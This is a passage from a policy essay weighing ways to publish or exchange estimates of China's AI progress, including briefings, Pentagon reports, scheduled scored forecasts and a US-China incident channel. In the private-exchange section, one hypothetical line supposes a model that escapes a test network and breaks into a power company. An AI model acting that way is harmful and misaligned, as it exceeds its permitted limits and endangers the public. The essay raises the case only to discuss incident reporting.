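| Scheduled public series with scored forecasts | Everyone | Anyone, once the deadlines pass | What the publisher expects the rival to do | On fixed dates, with the old figures kept |
| Private exchange with the rival | The two governments | Each side, as far as the other allows | Whatever each side tells the other | At the next meeting or through an alert |

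### Classified briefings

A briefing lets an analyst use the best evidence and answer questions about it. If the evidence changes overnight, the analyst can correct the estimate the next morning without a public argument. But officials may later repeat the conclusion without the evidence. Trump claimed a lead of at least a year, while CAISI measured one of six to eight months in 2026. He may have heard secret evidence for a longer lead, or he may have exaggerated. An analyst who knew which was true couldn't say so in public.

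Congress is considering briefings for developers as well. A Senate intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would start a three-year pilot programme, run by the National Security Agency's AI Security Center, to help share intelligence with frontier developers. The Senate Intelligence Committee also favours faster security clearances or one-time access for leading AI companies and researchers, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

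The senators want to warn companies about theft and sabotage, not to tell them how advanced Chinese AI is. Still, a developer that learns what Chinese spies are looking for also learns something about what Chinese laboratories lack. It could then cite secret briefings when lobbying, and critics without clearances couldn't answer it. The government could reduce this problem by telling companies only what they need to defend themselves.

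A secret estimate is most useful when it informs a particular decision. The Senate bill would require the director of national intelligence to analyse the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence. The president and the intelligence committees would get the analysis. But 90 days is half of a six-month lag, and a Chinese company could release a major model in that time, so the agencies should recheck the analysis just before the decision.

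### A classified report with a public summary

Congress has ordered one report of this kind. Section 1535 of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must assess how American adversaries might develop and use AI "across various time horizons", including any pursuit of AGI. It must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary of defense must send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027.

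*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), which AGORA provides in an unofficial copy, requires the report to be unclassified but allows a classified annex. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. This is better than letting officials decide afterwards whether to release anything, as they did with the Iran estimate in 2007.

However, the section doesn't require probabilities, a threshold for success or a record of disagreements. It also doesn't define AGI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that an earlier version of the bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Without a definition, the committee could write that an adversary "may pursue AGI" and nobody could show that the statement was wrong.

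The committee's membership is another weakness. The law names thirteen officials, including the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the officials in charge of research, budgets and weapons purchases. Only one, the under secretary for intelligence and security, works mainly on intelligence. The secretary can add other representatives, but all thirteen named officials come from the defence department, so CAISI and the CIA have no guaranteed seat. Many members run organisations that would get more money if the threat looked larger, which was also true of the Air Force during the missile gap. The committee could reduce suspicion of bias by asking CAISI to review the draft.

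The law also requires only one report, and the committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027. If a Chinese developer releases an unexpectedly strong model in February 2027, nobody has to update the public version. The duty to assess adversaries is also easy to miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the committee's work on strategy, technology and resources but doesn't mention rivals.

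The intelligence bills for 2027 would fill few of these gaps. The Senate version would write into law Directive 203, the agencies' rules on stating probability and confidence. The requirement would apply to all-source intelligence products, which might not include a report by a Pentagon steering committee. The Senate committee's summary of the bill lists no section that orders a public estimate of China's progress in AI.

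The House version shows that Congress can order a public estimate. According to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*, Representative Jim Himes added a requirement for an unclassified assessment of foreign threats to the 2026 midterm elections. Another amendment would withhold some of the intelligence director's funding until overdue election reports arrive, which shows that legal deadlines can be missed. A third would protect analysts from retribution by their leaders, but only for work on foreign influence in American elections. Analysts who write about Chinese AI could need the same protection, since an estimate of a longer or shorter lead could embarrass an administration.

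The best safeguard for this form is a rule that the public summary must give the same conclusions, probabilities and dissents as the secret version, with only the evidence removed. The Iraq white paper failed because officials also changed the conclusions. If the true probability would expose a source, the publisher should widen the range in both versions or leave the question out, rather than print a figure it doesn't believe.

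### Published measurements

CAISI's and AISI's tests of released models are the easiest estimates to defend, because a sceptic can repeat many of them and the agencies can publish them without a forecast that might prove wrong. Readers will still make their own forecasts from the results, as Sacks and Lutnick did with K3. A testing agency could add one sentence on what readers can't predict from its result, such as how soon the rival will release a better model.

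CAISI's own department also has interests at stake. The Commerce Department licenses chip exports, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Lutnick favours selling American chips to China while Bessent takes a harder line. An estimate that China is far behind could help Lutnick by making the sales look safe, but it could also help Bessent's side by suggesting that the limits on chips are working. Readers therefore can't correct for bias by simply adding or subtracting a month.

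Rules for economic statistics offer a better remedy. American agencies announce in advance when they will release important figures such as unemployment, and officials cannot comment on them until after publication. If CAISI released its results at a fixed time after each major Chinese model, a commerce secretary could still celebrate the results but would find it harder to delay disappointing ones.

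### A scheduled series with scored forecasts

Central banks already publish forecasts on a fixed schedule, although markets react to them and the forecasts are often wrong. Four times a year, each of the Federal Reserve's policymakers (19 when every seat is full) submits projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates. The Fed publishes the median, the full range, and a narrower range without the three highest and three lowest figures. It also publishes the average errors of past forecasts. Unlike analysts writing an intelligence estimate, the policymakers don't have to agree on wording, so readers can see how much they disagree.

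An AI series could work similarly. Each quarter, perhaps fifteen forecasters would give the date by which they expect a Chinese model to pass a fixed test, and the publisher would print the median, the range and the errors in past forecasts. The Fed's policymakers each base their projections on the interest rates they think appropriate. AI forecasters would likewise need to state what chip controls they assume, and preferably all assume the same ones.

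Readers can also score published ranges over time. If a publisher gives an 80 percent range for the lag each quarter, about 16 of the 20 lags measured over five years should fall inside their ranges. If the quarters were independent, a well-calibrated publisher would see 12 or fewer inside only about 3 percent of the time, but one new chip rule could push several lags in a row outside their ranges.

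The Bank of England's experience shows what can happen to such a series after a bad mistake. Since 1996 the Bank had drawn its inflation forecasts as a "fan chart", with a shaded area meant to contain the outcome nine times in ten. In November 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 5 percent the next April, but inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy prices. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. In 2024 he found that other central banks had made similar errors. He recommended replacing the fan charts, from which he thought the public learned little, with alternative scenarios.

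The Bank kept publishing forecasts after a large public error, so such an error need not end a series. Bernanke's criticism suggests that AI publishers shouldn't rely on a shaded range to convey uncertainty. Readers might learn more from two scenarios, one in which China keeps its access to foreign data centres and one in which it loses that access.

The comparison with central banks has limits. Statisticians publish an inflation figure every month, but a Chinese developer may release only one or two flagship models a year. The developer can also keep a model secret, which consumers can't do with the inflation rate. In many countries, central banks have legal protection from politicians, but CAISI does not.

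Publishing on a fixed schedule helps protect secret sources. If an agency publishes only when it learns something, the rival can tell from the publication date when the agency learned it. A quarterly report avoids this because it comes out whether or not there is news. A sudden change in the figures could still expose a source, so a public series should use only evidence that outsiders could find.

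Prediction markets could also leak secret evidence. Traders would probably bet on the same questions as those in the series, and an intelligence officer who bet on secret knowledge could move the price. The Senate bill would ban intelligence employees and contractors from betting in these markets on any subject about which they have nonpublic information. The ban would also cover former employees and contractors with clearances for two years after they leave.

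### A private exchange with the rival

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference between them is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing wrote "AI".

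Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at the meeting on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that nobody has explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

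According to Bessent, the two presidents also agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. As of mid-November, officials had also not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

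None of these announcements mentions sharing estimates of each other's progress, and Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up". The alert channel could still reveal progress by accident. If China warned that one of its models had escaped from a test network and broken into a power company, American officials would learn that the model could do this, so each side might hesitate to report the incidents that matter most. The governments could make reporting easier by agreeing that an alert need only describe the danger and how to stop it, not the model.

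An exchange of estimates could correct a dangerous belief without giving the press a figure to argue about. If American officials thought China was three months from a decisive capability, Chinese officials could try to show them that it wasn't. But China would say the same if it were three months away and wanted time. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged figures for their nuclear weapons, including 1,054 American launchers for intercontinental missiles and 1,398 Soviet ones. Each side could check the other's figures with satellites, but satellites can't show how capable an unreleased model is.

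The two governments could begin with models that both can already run. Their testers could run the same tests on K3, compare scores and find out why any scores differ. This would reveal almost nothing and make later claims about unreleased models easier to discuss, because both sides would know what the scores meant. But a private exchange can't replace publication, because allies, defenders and voters would see none of it.

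### The case for silence

The best argument against publishing is that officials can already brief the people who need an estimate. Publishing it mostly adds readers who will use it to support what they already believe, as the arguments over K3 show. It may also expose a source or frighten developers into cutting back on safety. A quarterly series could lead newspapers to report that China is catching up even when the change was smaller than the margin of error.

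For released models, this argument is wrong to assume that fewer bad estimates will circulate if careful publishers stay silent. Anyone can download an open-weight model and publish a test of it, and politicians will go on giving figures without a method. If the government testers had said nothing about K3, the public would have had only the reports that the American lead was gone.

Silence works much better for secret evidence about unreleased models. Few other people have that evidence, so an agency can keep it out of the debate by not publishing. Forecasts based on it are also the hardest to check and the most dangerous to sources. The case for silence is therefore stronger than the case for publishing, except when the public has to act on an urgent warning.

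An administration that chooses not to publish estimates should also keep its own officials from stating them publicly. If the president can claim a one-year lead while analysts may not comment, the public gets an estimate without any evidence.

### The case for a regular series

Of the five forms, only a scheduled series lets the public measure a forecaster's accuracy over time. It would also make revisions routine. The 2007 Iran estimate caused a shock partly because it came two years after the previous one. A quarterly change from 70 to 60 percent would probably attract much less attention.

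Critics can reply that a useful track record takes about five years to build, and the race may look completely different by then. If several groups answered the same questions, readers could compare their scores fairly, but they wouldn't learn the correct answers any sooner. In its first years, a series would therefore be valuable mainly for its clear questions and its record of how its estimates changed.

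Political pressure is a more serious objection. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures and cut its estimates for the two previous months. The bureau's fixed schedule, published methods and long record did not protect her. The head of an American agency that reported a shrinking lead over China might also be dismissed.

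This is a good reason not to leave the series to one government agency. A research group such as Epoch AI could run it from public evidence, with CAISI and AISI supplying test results. The group should disclose its funding and keep AI developers from choosing the questions. If American officials stopped CAISI from publishing, AISI could still test any open-weight model, though it would probably have less access to unreleased American models.

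Intelligence agencies could answer the same questions in secret, using everything they know, and publish only their average score once a year. An average over a hundred questions would reveal very little about any source, and it would show whether secret evidence improves the forecasts. The Canadian intelligence unit did something similar when it let researchers publish how accurate its forecasts were.
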